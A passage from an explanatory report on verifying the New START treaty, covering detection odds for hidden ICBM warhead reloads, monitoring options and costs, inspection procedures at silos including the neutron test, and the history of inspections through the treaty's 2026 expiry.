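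1 − exp(−λ*T*/2) = 1 − exp(−0.26) = 0.23

The study's first appendix uses the same reasoning but also counts the chance that inspectors arrive while a crew is at work. If crews handled eight missiles a day and spent half a day on each, they would be working at four of the 154 silos at any moment. This raises the chance of catching the cheating to about 24 per cent.

Once every missile had its warheads back, the next inspection would be certain to detect the cheating. With ten inspections a year, though, the average wait for that inspection would be more than five weeks.

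Ten inspections do badly here because the crews reload so quickly. If they managed only one missile a day, they would need 154 days, and the same formula gives an 88 per cent chance of catching them before they finished. Edenburn and Trost called their figure of twelve hours per missile a rough estimate, and loading eight missiles a day would keep four crews working around the clock. A slower or less practised operation would be easier to catch.

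#### The price of early warning

Edenburn and Trost then set a stricter standard of a 90 per cent chance of discovery before crews had reloaded 30 missiles, which could carry 300 warheads. Meeting it would take about 2,000 warhead inspections a year, or five or six a day, at a cost of roughly $20 million. They assumed that inspectors would live in Russia, because a team flying in for a single inspection cost $142,000, while a resident team could do 639 a year for less than $10,000 each. Inspectors would also have to arrive with too little warning for crews to hide what they were doing, which Edenburn and Trost acknowledged would depart significantly from START's procedures.

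Satellites would need even more looks, because a picture helps only if it catches the door open or loading equipment nearby. With crews at four of the 154 silos, a picture of one silo taken at random has a 2.6 per cent chance of catching them, and it takes about 88 pictures to reach 90 per cent:

1 − (1 − 4/154)^88 = 0.90

Reloading 30 missiles would take 3.75 days. Taking 88 pictures every 3.75 days comes to about 8,500 a year, close to the study's figure of roughly 9,000. Edenburn and Trost estimate the cost at $46 million a year, although their price of $4,000 for each silo photographed gives $36 million for 9,000 pictures.

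Working faster would not help a cheating country avoid the satellites. Twice as many crews would have twice as many doors open at once, but for half as many days, so the effects cancel out. Speed does help against inspectors who look inside the silos. At 2,000 inspections a year, the chance of discovery reaches 90 per cent after 11 missiles if crews reload one a day, after 29 if they reload eight a day, and after 69 if they reload 64 a day.

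The Federation's confidence in satellites was therefore reasonable for a very large reload but less reasonable for a smaller one. To have a 90 per cent chance of noticing the reload before all 154 missiles were ready, satellites would need to photograph about 1,700 silos a year, or fewer than five a day. To have the same chance of noticing it before the thirtieth missile was ready, they would need to photograph five times as many.

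### Cheaper ways to watch a silo

Edenburn and Trost compared these two methods with several others, which they sorted into three classes. In random monitoring with confirmation, inspectors check whether a missile still lacks its warheads, either by looking at it or by using a sensor that shows whether the silo door has stayed shut since they last looked. Random monitoring without confirmation can detect a reload only while the crew is at work. Continuous monitoring checks every silo at least once every twelve hours, the time a reload takes. The table gives the approximate yearly cost of meeting the 90 per cent standard.

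| Class | Method | Checks a year | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With confirmation | Inspectors open silos and count warheads | 2,000 | $20 million | The host must open several silos every day |
| With confirmation | Inspectors visit and read door sensors | 2,000 | $4.5 million | The host can tamper with sensors between visits |
| Without confirmation | Satellites photograph silos | 9,000 | $46 million | The host can predict when a satellite will pass |
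| Without confirmation | Aircraft photograph silos | 9,000 | $3 million | Bad weather, and advance notice of flights |
| Continuous | Teams drive from silo to silo | Over 112,000 | $45 million | Many inspectors must live near the bases |
| Continuous | Unmanned aircraft patrol the fields | Over 112,000 | $9 million | Bad weather, and constant flights over the bases |
| Continuous | Door sensors report by satellite | Constant | $3.6 million | False alarms and unproven equipment |

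The quickest methods avoid opening the silo. Edenburn and Trost favoured a door sensor with two parts, one on the door and the other on the rim where the door closes. A magnetic switch and a beam between the parts would each register an opening, and using both would reduce false alarms. Other devices in the sensor's sealed box would record attempts to tamper with it. Three inspectors with a laptop could read the sensors on twelve silos in a day, whereas a team counting warheads could inspect two.

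For about $4,000 more per silo, the box could send its readings by satellite. Inspectors would then visit each silo once a year for maintenance and take home a few randomly chosen boxes to examine for tampering.

A door sensor shows only that the load is the same as when inspectors last counted it, so it depends on a good first count. Crews sometimes have to open the door to service a missile, and after each opening the inspecting side would have to accept the host's explanation or count again. This is a bigger drawback for missiles on active duty than for the deactivated ones in the study. A host could also open doors often, or let the equipment fail, until nobody trusted the alarms.

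One team with aircraft can cover many silos, which makes the method seem cheap, but it works only if crews never know when the aircraft will come. The SS-18 fields were in two pairs about 1,600 kilometres apart, and the unmanned Predator flew at about 200 kilometres an hour. A crew in the west that saw the aircraft leave for the eastern fields might have thirteen hours to work unobserved. Edenburn and Trost proposed having the aircraft turn back at random, so that no crew could count on twelve hours alone.

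Cloud is another difficulty because it can easily hide a twelve-hour job. The skies over the western fields were overcast 40 to 60 per cent of the time between November and January, and a cheat could wait for such weather. Manned aircraft could fly below the cloud, and radar could see through it at extra cost.

The study recommended further work on three methods: sensors that inspectors read, sensors that report by satellite, and aircraft. It ranked them by cost and chance of detection, but did not quantify false alarms, breakdowns, tampering or the likelihood that Russia would agree. These factors could easily change the ranking, especially for the sensors, which nobody had yet tried on a silo door.

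### Combining measures

A cheat has to get past every measure in use. The Office of Technology Assessment described a method from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that estimates the chance of this by multiplying the chances of escaping each measure. Milburn and Watman did the same for the stages of a weapons programme. In Edenburn and Trost's scenario, ten inspections a year would miss the reloading of the whole force about 76 per cent of the time, and a thousand random satellite pictures a year, costing about $4 million, would miss it 25 per cent of the time. If the two are independent, both would miss it 19 per cent of the time (0.76 × 0.25), so together they have an 81 per cent chance of catching it.

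The Livermore method also shows where extra effort is wasted. In its example, a cheat could make missile components in two ways, with a 90 per cent chance of escaping notice by the first and 80 per cent by the second. Better monitoring of the first way helps only until the chance of escaping notice that way falls to 80 per cent, because after that the cheat will switch to the second. Similarly, thousands of silo inspections would do little to stop a government from cheating if it could load weapons onto its bombers instead.

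### When a small chance is enough to deter

Gottemoeller (2010), in *The New START Treaty*, told senators that cheating is best deterred when the chance of detection is high, the benefit is low and the cost of exposure is high. The three can offset one another. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, cheating pays on average only when:

(1 − *p*) × gain from success > *p* × loss from exposure

With a 24 per cent chance of getting caught, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the loss from being caught is a little over three times the gain from going undetected. If the chance rises to 65 per cent, a loss about half as large as the gain is enough.

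According to the Senate report, Russia could expect to lose a lot and gain little by cheating. The United States could respond to a violation by adding more warheads to its own missiles than Russia had added, and Russia could get much of the benefit legally by building more missiles within the limits and storing warheads for them. Even a modest risk of being caught might deter a government in that position.

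Inspectors can deter more cheating by being unpredictable. Mathematicians have studied how to do this since about 1961, at first for a nuclear test ban (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996, *Inspection games in arms control*). An inspection game is a model in which one player has a limited number of inspections and a second player decides whether and when to cheat. *Recursive Inspection Games* (Von Stengel, 2014) analyses games in which the second player can see each inspection and count how many are left.

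Suppose an inspector can make one inspection, in either half of a year, and the owner's loss from being caught equals the gain from cheating undetected. The inspector should inspect in the first half with a probability of one third, and otherwise save the inspection for the second. An owner who cheats in the first half then gets away with it two times in three and is caught one time in three, for an average gain of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. An owner who waits, and cheats only if the inspection has already been used, also gains 1/3 on average. Von Stengel proved that if the inspector commits to such a random schedule in advance, the owner does best to obey the rules while any inspections remain and to cheat once they have run out.

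This suggests inspectors shouldn't use up their quota early. If they made their tenth visit in September, crews working at the speed in the Sandia study could reload every SS-18 before the new year. The model overstates the danger in one respect, because it assumes inspectors can detect only violations that happen during an inspection. That is true of a satellite looking for an open door, but an overloaded missile will still be overloaded when inspections resume in January. Von Stengel suggested that a treaty could set an average frequency of inspections and schedule them by public random draw, so the owner would never see the quota run out.

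None of this deters a government that expects to be caught and no longer cares. A leader preparing for war, or for an open break with the treaty, might need to hide the extra warheads for only three weeks, so an inspection in the sixth week would come too late. American officials relied on their own forces to protect against this. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, assured the Senate that more Russian warheads would have little effect on the American ability to retaliate, because submarines at sea and bombers on alert would survive an attack however many warheads Russia had. The United States could also put more submarines and bombers on alert.

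Bond asked what the treaty was worth if no amount of Russian cheating would matter militarily. He also thought a large breakout would be dangerous for political reasons, whatever happened to the submarines. But Gates's argument was about the worst case, in which the treaty had already failed. In ordinary years, the limits and inspections served to spare planners the guesswork that General Chilton had described.

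## A New START silo inspection step by step

The odds of catching a cheat depend on inspectors getting a correct count from the missile they pick. New START had detailed rules for this, mostly in its *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, which even specified how many torches a team could carry. Many of the rules were meant to stop the host from changing what inspectors would see, and many others to stop inspectors from seeing more than they needed.

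### An exact number for each missile

The United States and Russia had seven years from February 2011 to get down to New START's three ceilings: 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. Each could choose its own mix of weapons within those totals. New START counted the reentry vehicles actually on each missile, whereas START I had assigned the same number of warheads to every missile of a type.

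The two methods gave very different totals. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that the last START I data exchange, in July 2009, listed more than 5,900 deployed American warheads. The Pentagon put the real number below 2,200.

Bombers were an exception. Neither country kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers day to day, so an exact count would have been zero. The treaty instead counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

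START I set only a maximum number of warheads, so inspectors had to confirm only that a missile didn't exceed it. Under New START, the host declared an exact number for each missile, and inspectors had to report a discrepancy if they found more or fewer. Finding fewer would hardly be alarming, but it would show that the host's records were unreliable.

The table lists the main changes for silo-based missiles and the inspections around them.

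| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads counted for a missile | The number assigned to its type | The number of reentry vehicles on it |
| What inspectors confirmed | No more than the assigned number | Exactly the declared number |
| An empty silo whose missile was still at the base | Counted as holding a missile | Counted as non-deployed |
| Kinds of inspection, apart from exhibitions | Nine | Two |
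| Watch at missile factories | Permanent, for mobile ICBMs | None, but 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left |
| Serial numbers for the treaty database | Mobile missiles | All ICBMs, submarine missiles and heavy bombers |
| Time allowed to bring inspectors to a base | Nine hours | 24 hours |

According to the Congressional Research Service, the changes reflected the two countries' new relationship, the different limits inspectors now had to check, and a wish to make verification cheaper and simpler.

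Each side could make ten Type One inspections a year, at bases with deployed missiles or bombers. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* states that no more than two bases could receive a second visit in the same year. Each side could also make eight Type Two inspections a year, which covered weapons that were not deployed, at places such as depots, repair plants and test ranges, and could confirm that a silo had been destroyed. Only Type One inspections let inspectors count the warheads on a missile.

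### Landing

The inspecting country gave at least 32 hours' notice of when its team would land. Each country had two airports where inspectors could enter, and each airport served its own list of bases, so the host could narrow down the team's destination but not be sure of it.

A team had up to ten inspectors, drawn from a list of up to 300. The host could object to people on the list only if they faced criminal charges on its territory, had a criminal conviction, had been expelled by the host, or had broken the inspection rules. Without this limit, the host might have kept out the most experienced inspectors.

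Escorts examined the team's equipment at the airport and could impound anything that might serve a purpose other than inspection. Inspectors could bring mostly simple items, such as tape measures, compasses, pocket calculators and 100 tamper-proof seals. They could not use their own electronic devices at the base. The host supplied the camera, and only an escort could take photographs.

The host also supplied two satellite-navigation receivers, which inspectors used to confirm that they were at the right silo. A dishonest host could have rigged the receivers to show a false position, so the two governments agreed in advance on the coordinates of four reference points near each airport. An escort picked one point and an inspector picked another. A receiver passed if its readings at both points were within 12 arcseconds (12/3,600 of a degree) of the agreed latitude and longitude. Inspectors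 then sealed the receivers in a case, which the escorts kept until the team reached the silo.

### Naming the base

Within four hours of landing, the team leader told the escorts in writing which base the team would inspect. The host then had up to an hour to freeze movements there, and up to 24 hours to get the team to the base. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that the longer deadline allowed for safe travel and made late arrivals less common.

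During the freeze, crews at a silo base could not open a closed silo door, begin removing a missile, or begin work on its reentry vehicles. Nobody could take a missile, or a closed vehicle large enough to hold one, off the base. Emergency work was exempt, but the inspectors could cancel the visit if the host used this exemption.

The freeze was necessary because a day is long enough to tamper with a missile. Edenburn and Trost assumed that loading takes twelve hours. If unloading takes as long, one crew could remove the extra warheads from two missiles before the inspectors arrived. No inspector was at the base yet to see whether crews obeyed the freeze, although a satellite might detect an open silo door.

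A stronger safeguard was that the host still did not know which silo the inspectors would choose. If it had overloaded 15 of the 150 missiles at a base, it would have to unload all 15 to be safe. That would take 180 hours of work, enough to keep eight crews busy for almost the whole day, and the crews would have to open 15 doors that were supposed to stay shut.

Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota got 24 hours' notice of its first New START inspection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New START Comes to Minot*. Ten Russian inspectors arrived on 23 August 2011 to check the base's Minuteman III missiles and silos. Because Minot has both ICBMs and nuclear bombers, it could receive up to four short-notice inspections in a treaty year.

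### Declaring every missile before the choice of silo

The visit began with a briefing of no more than an hour. An escort gave the team leader written figures for the whole base, including how many missiles of each type were deployed, how many warheads they carried in total, and how many reentry vehicles were on each missile. The figures also covered empty silos and spare missiles.

The team leader then chose a silo for the warhead count, again in writing. The host had therefore committed to a number for every missile without knowing which one the inspectors would check. If the inspectors had named the silo first, the host could have given the true number for that missile and false numbers for the rest.

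Inspectors could also add up the numbers for individual missiles and compare the result with the total for the base. A base that declared 100 missiles with one reentry vehicle each and 50 with three should have had a total of 250. If the host had secretly put three on one of the first 100, it could declare them, which would raise its total, or leave them out and hope the inspectors chose a different silo.

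If the base had declared any silos empty, the team leader could also choose one of those. After a crew opened the door, inspectors looked inside to confirm that the silo held no missile. If they found one, they could count its reentry vehicles too, so it was risky to hide a loaded missile in a silo declared empty.

Once the team leader had chosen which silos to inspect, the freeze ended at the others but continued at the chosen ones until inspectors arrived. The drive could be long, because silos may be far from the maintenance buildings where the briefing took place.

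### Confirming the silo and the missile

At the silo, inspectors checked the seal on the receiver's case, and an escort took a position reading with an inspector taking part. The reading had to be within 12 seconds of the silo's declared latitude and longitude. Twelve seconds is about 370 metres of latitude and, at Minot, about 250 metres of longitude.

If the host had declared a silo's coordinates only to the nearest minute, the tolerance was a full minute, or nearly two kilometres of latitude. A neighbouring silo might then also match, but the rules still treated the chosen silo as confirmed. The check could expose a host that took inspectors to another part of the missile field, but it could not always rule out a switch with a neighbouring silo.

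If the reading did not match, the escort could try another spot and then the second receiver. If that also failed, the inspectors recorded the problem and carried on. A mismatch therefore could not end the visit, whether the cause was a faulty receiver or a false location.

Inspectors could also read the missile's unique identifier, a serial number that the owner had put on its first stage and was not allowed to change. They could not see the first stage of a missile in a silo, so the owner repeated the number on or near the silo. They could then compare this number with the one in the treaty database. If the same number appeared at two bases, or a missile had a number that was not in the database, the owner would have to explain the discrepancy.

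But at a silo, inspectors read only a copy of the number and had to trust that it belonged to the missile inside. The number was better evidence for a spare missile in a warehouse, where inspectors could read it on the missile itself or its container. In both cases, the owner chose the size of its characters and the escort chose where inspectors stood, as long as they could read it from there.

### From the silo door to the count

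Escorts then showed the inspectors where to stand. From there, the inspectors had to be able to see the upper edge of the silo and any vehicle or container that entered or left the area. The spot had to be within 50 metres of the silo, unless the team leader agreed to one farther away with a clearer view.

The host decided when to open the door but had to tell the inspectors beforehand. From that moment, the inspectors could keep the edge of the silo in sight until the front section was ready for viewing or had left the silo. Escorts had to satisfy the inspectors that nothing passing in or out contained a reentry vehicle. Otherwise, a crew could have cheated by smuggling out extra reentry vehicles or by bringing in a second front section with the right number of them.

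As under START I, the host could show the front section in the silo, beside it, in a vehicle or at a separate site. In the last case, the sequence was:

1. Inspectors looked inside the vehicles and equipment that the crew would use.
2. The crew detached the front section and lifted it out of the silo.
3. A group of inspectors looked down at the top of the missile, for up to three minutes each, to confirm that the crew had removed the whole front section. START I had allowed two inspectors one minute.
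4. Inspectors followed the vehicle carrying the front section to the site without losing sight of it.
5. They searched the room there for other reentry vehicles before the crew took off the shroud.
6. The inspectors left the room and watched or sealed every exit. The crew then removed the shroud and covered the reentry vehicles.
7. Each inspector had up to 15 minutes to look at the front section from no more than five metres away.
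8. Before the crew put the shroud back, inspectors searched the room again and looked under the shroud.

The crew could do its secret work in private because anything it took off the missile would still be in the room, and the last search was meant to find any reentry vehicle hidden there. If the host prepared the front section inside a vehicle, inspectors watched that vehicle instead of the room and searched it afterwards.

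During the count, the escort chose where the inspectors stood but had to give them a clear view of the covered reentry vehicles. The inspectors had no right to touch or measure anything on the front section. Counting up to ten reentry vehicles takes much less than the 15 minutes allowed, so the limit did not make the count harder, but it did leave inspectors less time to study the missile.

### Three kinds of cover

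START I required that covers not hamper the count, but left room for years of argument about what that meant. New START kept this requirement and defined three kinds of cover.

| Cover | Construction | What inspectors could do before the crew put it on |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Rigid throughout, with a fixed shape | See it and measure it |
| Soft | No fixed shape, and nothing hard except a cap that protects the nose tip | See it in a way that showed its general shape |
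| Combined | Hard parts under a soft outer layer, with a fixed shape once assembled | See it assembled, and measure its height and the diameter of its base |

Each reentry vehicle had its own cover, or its own cone within a combined cover, so inspectors could count the vehicles without seeing their shape or surface. Inspectors could measure hard and combined covers to check that the host had not hidden two vehicles under one large cone. The first time a country used a hard or combined cover, it also had to demonstrate the cover during the inspection.

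A single hard cover could fit over the whole front section if it had a separate cone for each reentry vehicle. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, this let the US Navy keep using the kind of cover it had used under START I. Russia had disputed that cover for years, but the new treaty's definitions allowed it.

Soft covers gave inspectors less information, because inspectors could not measure them and loose cloth can hang in much the same way over different objects. Russian inspectors had already raised this problem at Minuteman III bases under START I. The requirement to show a soft cover's general shape helped, but inspectors still had to judge by eye.

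A host could also have put a cover over a dummy, and inspectors would have counted it as a reentry vehicle. It had little reason to do this, because the dummy would count toward its limit of 1,550 warheads. If it later replaced the dummy with a real warhead, its total would stay the same.

### The neutron test

A front section can also carry objects that are not reentry vehicles, such as decoys and ballast weights, which may look much like warheads under a cover. New START did not count non-nuclear objects on a missile that carried at least one nuclear-armed reentry vehicle. The two governments assumed that nobody would gain by mixing nuclear and conventional warheads on the same missile. Russia's 2003 statement about the SS-18 had provided a similar assumption for that missile, and New START applied it to all types of missile.

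If an escort said an object was not nuclear, the team leader could ask for proof, and the host had to satisfy the inspectors. The host could use a neutron detector to do this, but as under START I, inspectors could not insist on its use. They also had no right to point the detector at a reentry vehicle to learn what was inside.

#### Trusting the detector

The inspecting country supplied the detector unless both governments had agreed to use the host's. Each side had reason to distrust the other's equipment, since the inspectors' detector might record more than a neutron count and the host's might miss a warhead.

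The host therefore received a sample of each foreign model to examine before it allowed any into the country. It could also partly take apart each set on arrival, and the sets then stayed at the airport in sealed containers. The American version used detectors that Sandia National Laboratories had built for the purpose. They were filled with helium-3, a gas used to detect neutrons.

Any object would pass a check with a dead detector, so inspectors had to test the detector. When testing American equipment in Russia, for example, they held a small neutron source against the detector and calculated its sensitivity. The result had to be within 15 per cent of the value the laboratory had marked on the detector. They repeated the test at the base. If no detector worked there, the inspection continued without one.

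#### Taking the measurement

The *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* sets out the measurement in five steps:

1. The crew moved the object at least 50 metres from the front section, so that neutrons from the real warheads would not affect the result. It could do this out of the inspectors' sight, but they first searched the site for similar objects and then watched or sealed the exits. This stopped the crew from swapping the object for a harmless copy.
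2. An escort took two readings of the natural background, also at least 50 metres from the front section. Their average was B. If B was more than 450 counts, the escort had to find another place.
3. The inspectors calculated a threshold from B.
4. The inspectors chose a point on the object. An escort placed the detector between seven centimetres and two metres from it and took two more readings.
5. If the average of these two readings, rounded up, was no higher than the threshold, both sides recorded the object as non-nuclear.

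The threshold was:

B + 4√B, rounded up to a whole number

Suppose the two background readings are 96 and 104. Their average is 100, and the square root of that is 10, so the threshold is 100 + 4 × 10 = 140. If the readings next to the object are 109 and 112, their average is 110.5, which rounds up to 111. This is below the threshold, so the object passes.

The host could also leave the object on the front section during the measurement. It could then shield the detector from the warheads or move the warheads at least 50 metres away, but it did not have to do either. In that case inspectors used a multiplier, not necessarily four, that the two governments had agreed on in the treaty's commission.

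#### Why the threshold is four sigma

Neutrons arrive at random, so two readings of the same background will usually differ. If the average count is B, single readings have a standard deviation, or typical spread, of √B. Averaging two readings halves the variance (the standard deviation squared) from B to B/2.

The test compares one average of two readings with another. If the object gives off no neutrons, both averages vary in the same way around the same background, and the variance of the difference between them is:

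B/2 + B/2 = B

The standard deviation of the difference is therefore √B, and a margin of 4√B is four standard deviations, or four sigma. For B = 100, the standard deviation is 10 and the margin is 40. By the usual approximation, a harmless object would exceed it about once in 30,000 tests. The true rate is somewhat higher, because a low background reading also lowers the margin, but still well under one in 1,000.

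Taking two readings on each side makes a harmless object less likely to fail the test. With only one reading on each side, the standard deviation of the difference would be √(100 + 100), or about 14, so the same margin of 40 would be only 2.8 standard deviations. A harmless object would then fail about once in 400 tests.

The high threshold protects the host from false accusations, but it also lets weak sources through. With a background of 100 counts, an object that added 40 to the average reading would pass about half the time, while one that added 80 would almost always fail.

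Counting for longer makes the test more sensitive. If inspectors count for four times as long, the counts from the background and the object both quadruple, but the margin only doubles, from 40 to 80. When the inspecting country supplied the detector, it could choose a counting time between 5 and 150 seconds. A higher natural background widens the margin without adding any neutrons from the object. The limit of 450 reduced this problem by keeping the margin to at most about 85 counts.

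#### What a pass proves

A pass shows only that the detector found no significant source of neutrons. Plutonium gives off enough neutrons to be fairly easy to detect, but weapons-grade uranium gives off far fewer, and shielding inside the object could absorb some. The test also can't show what the object is for, since decoys and ballast weights would give the same result.

A reading above the threshold does not prove that the object is a warhead. Both sides would record the figure, and the host would have to find another way to convince the inspectors that the object was not one. If the only convincing proof would reveal how a decoy worked, the host might prefer to leave the question open. The inspectors would then leave without knowing what the object was, and their government would have to decide how much that mattered.

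### Spare missiles and the report

Inspectors could check the maintenance buildings, where the base kept any spare missiles, either while others on the team were at the silo or after the warhead count. They had up to 24 hours for this inspection. They compared the number, types and identifiers of the spare missiles with the declaration, and looked for any missiles the host had not declared.

As under the INF Treaty, inspectors could look inside a container or building only if it was large enough to hold an object of a specified size. On American ICBM bases, that object was 7 metres long and 1.68 metres in diameter. On Russian bases, it was 19.5 metres long and 1.95 metres in diameter. The American length was shorter because the United States maintained and moved its missiles in stages, and the first stage alone counted as a missile. Russia kept many of its missiles whole in long canisters.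 Inspectors applied the rule with a 3 per cent allowance, so that a host could not keep them out by making a container a few centimetres too small.

The size rule did not apply when inspectors searched the chosen silo for reentry vehicles. A reentry vehicle fits in a much smaller box than a missile does, so inspectors at the silo could look inside anything that might hold one. Elsewhere on the base, the host could legally keep spare warheads in small containers that inspectors had no right to open.

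If something about a building or object remained unclear, the inspectors could ask for a photograph. They agreed with the escort on the angle, and the escort placed a measuring stick against the object to show its size. The team leader and an escort signed the prints and attached them to the inspection report, so both governments had the same evidence if they disagreed later.

The signed report recorded the silo's coordinates and any measurements or neutron test results. The team leader could add a complaint about the escorts' conduct, and an escort could reply. Escorts could complain about the inspectors in the same way. The two sides did not have to agree before the team left, because their governments could take up the matter later in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, New START's successor to the START I commission.

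The team could then go straight to a second base if it had said on arrival that it might. It did not have to name that base until it was finishing work at the first, and the host again had 24 hours to get the team there. Otherwise the team returned to the airport and normally left the country within a day. Inspectors could not make public what they had learned unless both governments agreed, even after they stopped being inspectors.

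## What the inspections found and how they ended, 2011–2026

New START kept inspectors' findings confidential, so outsiders have never seen the inspection reports. But outsiders can see the number of visits and notifications, the totals each side declared twice a year, and the State Department's annual judgement on Russian compliance.

### Nine years of visits

Each side used all 18 of its inspections in 2011, according to *New START Treaty Implementation Update*, a State Department paper of 2012. The Arms Control Association reported that the two sides had made 252 inspections by February 2018. Full use of both quotas for seven years would produce the same number (2 × 18 × 7). The Federation of American Scientists put the count at 294 in early 2019, and buzb.uz's *New START expires* gives a final figure of more than 300.

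The two sides had exchanged 23,609 notifications of movements, launches and other changes by 7 April 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War*. That averages about six a day since 2011. They also held four exhibitions in the first year or so. Russia showed its RS-24 mobile missile, and the United States showed two types of bomber and a missile submarine it had converted, according to the State Department.

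The table gives the totals each side declared. The 2011 figures come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting* and the rest from later government releases.

| Date | US warheads | US deployed missiles and bombers | Russian warheads | Russian deployed missiles and bombers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | 1,800 | 882 | 1,537 | 521 |
| February 2018 | 1,350 | 652 | 1,444 | 527 |
| March 2021 | 1,357 | 651 | 1,456 | 517 |
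| September 2021 | 1,389 | 665 | 1,458 | 527 |
| March 2022 | 1,515 | 686 | 1,474 | 526 |
| September 2022 | 1,420 | 659 | 1,549 | 540 |
| March 2023 | 1,419 | 662 | Not provided | Not provided |

The United States made most of the cuts. When the treaty took effect, Russia was already under the warhead ceiling and far under the ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia only had to cut its launchers and bombers, including empty launchers, from 865 to 800, while the United States had to cut its own from 1,124 to 800.

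The totals also changed considerably between declarations. The American count rose by 126 warheads in the six months to March 2022 and fell by 95 in the next six. The Federation of American Scientists estimated in *Amidst Nuclear Saber Rattling, New START Treaty Demonstrates Importance* that submarines accounted for almost all of the rise. Swings of this size became important when Russia stopped declaring its numbers.

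### Converted submarine tubes and bombers

The United States met its launcher ceiling partly by converting weapons so they no longer counted toward it. The Navy disabled 56 missile tubes, four on each of its 14 ballistic missile submarines, and the Air Force converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons. In February 2018 the United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers.

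Russia did not accept the conversions. It complained that it could not verify that the tubes and bombers could not be returned to nuclear use, and it wrote to the US Congress about it. If the 97 converted items had still counted, the American total would have been 897. The United States answered that it had followed conversion rules that Russia had agreed to. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that those rules did not require a conversion to be irreversible. The two sides discussed the matter in the treaty's commission for years without settling it. Russia was still complaining in late 2021, when it also objected to how the United States classified some training silos.

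The American answer was a sound reading of the treaty, but Russia's worry that a shipyard might later restore the tubes was also reasonable. It was much like Senator Jackson's worry about the Soviet control silos. START I had largely avoided this problem for silos by requiring the owner to dig them up. New START made conversion cheaper and easier, but it led to a permanent argument about whether the conversions would last.

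### The critics of 2010

The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26 on 22 December 2010, after more than 20 hearings. Critics such as Senator Bond argued that its verification was weaker than START I's. It allowed 18 short-notice inspections a year, down from 28 under START I, ended permanent monitoring at the Votkinsk missile factory, and did not count warheads in storage. According to the Congressional Research Service, some critics also thought the treaty unnecessary because they expected Russia to reduce its forces anyway.

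In reply to the first complaint, the Union of Concerned Scientists said that a Type One visit combined two START I inspections, one to check the declared data and one to count reentry vehicles, so ten Type One and eight Type Two visits were equivalent to 28 START I inspections. Russia also had far fewer sites to inspect than the Soviet Union had declared, and the yearly quota for warhead counts was still ten.

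The record mostly supports the defenders on this point. Both sides used their quotas. The State Department first declined to certify Russian compliance in January 2023, citing Russia's refusal to allow inspections. Nothing published suggests that inspectors had been running out of visits.

The effect of losing the factory watch is harder to judge. Under New START the United States relied on 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left the plant, and these notices stopped in 2023. By then no Americans were at the gate to count missiles. But Russia would probably have sent a permanent team home as well, since it was refusing every other kind of inspection. It is also unclear what secret production the watch might have caught, because New START did not limit the number of spare missiles.

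Of the critics' complaints, the one about stored warheads now looks strongest. On 6 February 2026, the day after the treaty expired, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, said that the United States had non-deployed nuclear capacity it could use if the president ordered it. Three days earlier, Gottemoeller, who had negotiated the treaty, warned senators that Russia could quickly get ahead in adding warheads if the United States began to expand its deployed force. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reported both statements. New START had not reduced the stored warheads that either country would draw on. The defenders could fairly answer that the United States had not wanted a limit on stored warheads in 2010, because it valued its own as a hedge.

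Russia's declared warhead counts are evidence against the forecast that it would shrink its forces without a treaty. It declared 1,537 warheads in 2011 and 1,549 in 2022, which looks more like a buildup to the treaty limit than a reduction.

The treaty's greatest weakness was that inspections could stop while everything else continued. Inspectors worked for about nine of the treaty's fifteen years.

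### No known major failure

Mauricio Baker, a researcher who studied nuclear verification for its lessons about AI, wrote in April 2023 that the strongest verification systems had no known major failure. This fairly describes the public record, but the record would not include undetected violations, so its strength as evidence depends on how likely a violation was to be discovered.

For New START it is possible to estimate that chance. Each side's quota came to 70 Type One inspections in the first seven years. Some went to bomber bases, so suppose that 50 were counts on Russian missiles, that inspectors chose the missiles at random, and that every count matched the declaration. If 6 per cent of the missiles had been overloaded throughout, the chance of 50 clean counts in a row would have been:

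0.94^50 = 0.045, or less than one in 20

Six per cent of a 500-missile force is 30 missiles, which would carry 150 undeclared warheads if each had five extra, as in Senator Bond's example. A sustained violation much larger than that would very likely have produced a discrepancy, and the State Department would have found repeated discrepancies hard to reconcile with its yearly certifications. Baker's observation is therefore good evidence that the system worked for violations that large.

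The record is much weaker evidence about smaller or shorter violations. Fifty random counts could easily have missed a few overloaded missiles, or a large reload that lasted only a few weeks. The record also provides little evidence about places that inspectors had no right to enter. The SS-23s that INF inspectors missed came to light in 1990, as communist rule in Eastern Europe was ending. If the governments there had survived, those missiles might still be missing from the INF record.

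Baker was also writing two months after Russia suspended New START. By then the United States was losing its ability to determine how many warheads Russia had deployed, which was the purpose of the inspections. Whether this counts as a failure of verification depends partly on how failure is defined. The inspections had not missed anything that anyone knows of, but they depended on a host that could end them at will. At least the refusal was obvious at once, whereas a successful deception would have given the United States no warning.

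### From a pause to a refusal

In March 2020 the two governments agreed to pause inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The treaty's commission stopped meeting too, but the twice-yearly declarations and the notifications continued.

The treaty was due to expire in February 2021. The first Trump administration wanted to replace it with one that included China and covered every type of Russian nuclear weapon. In the second half of 2020, it tried instead to negotiate a short extension with Russia, but failed. The Biden administration offered the full five-year extension the treaty allowed, and Russia accepted. On 3 February 2021, when the extension took effect, Secretary of State Antony Blinken listed on-site inspections among the treaty's benefits, although there had been none for almost eleven months.

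Schneider (2022), in *Trust Without Verification*, complained that the State Department had hardly mentioned the pause in inspections. In a February 2021 fact sheet, the department praised the verification system without saying that inspections had stopped, and it also left the pause out of its 2021 report to Congress. It acknowledged the pause in the 2022 report. Schneider was a critic of the treaty, but the complaint was justified, because senators who had approved New START partly for its inspections had reason to expect to be told promptly that they had stopped.

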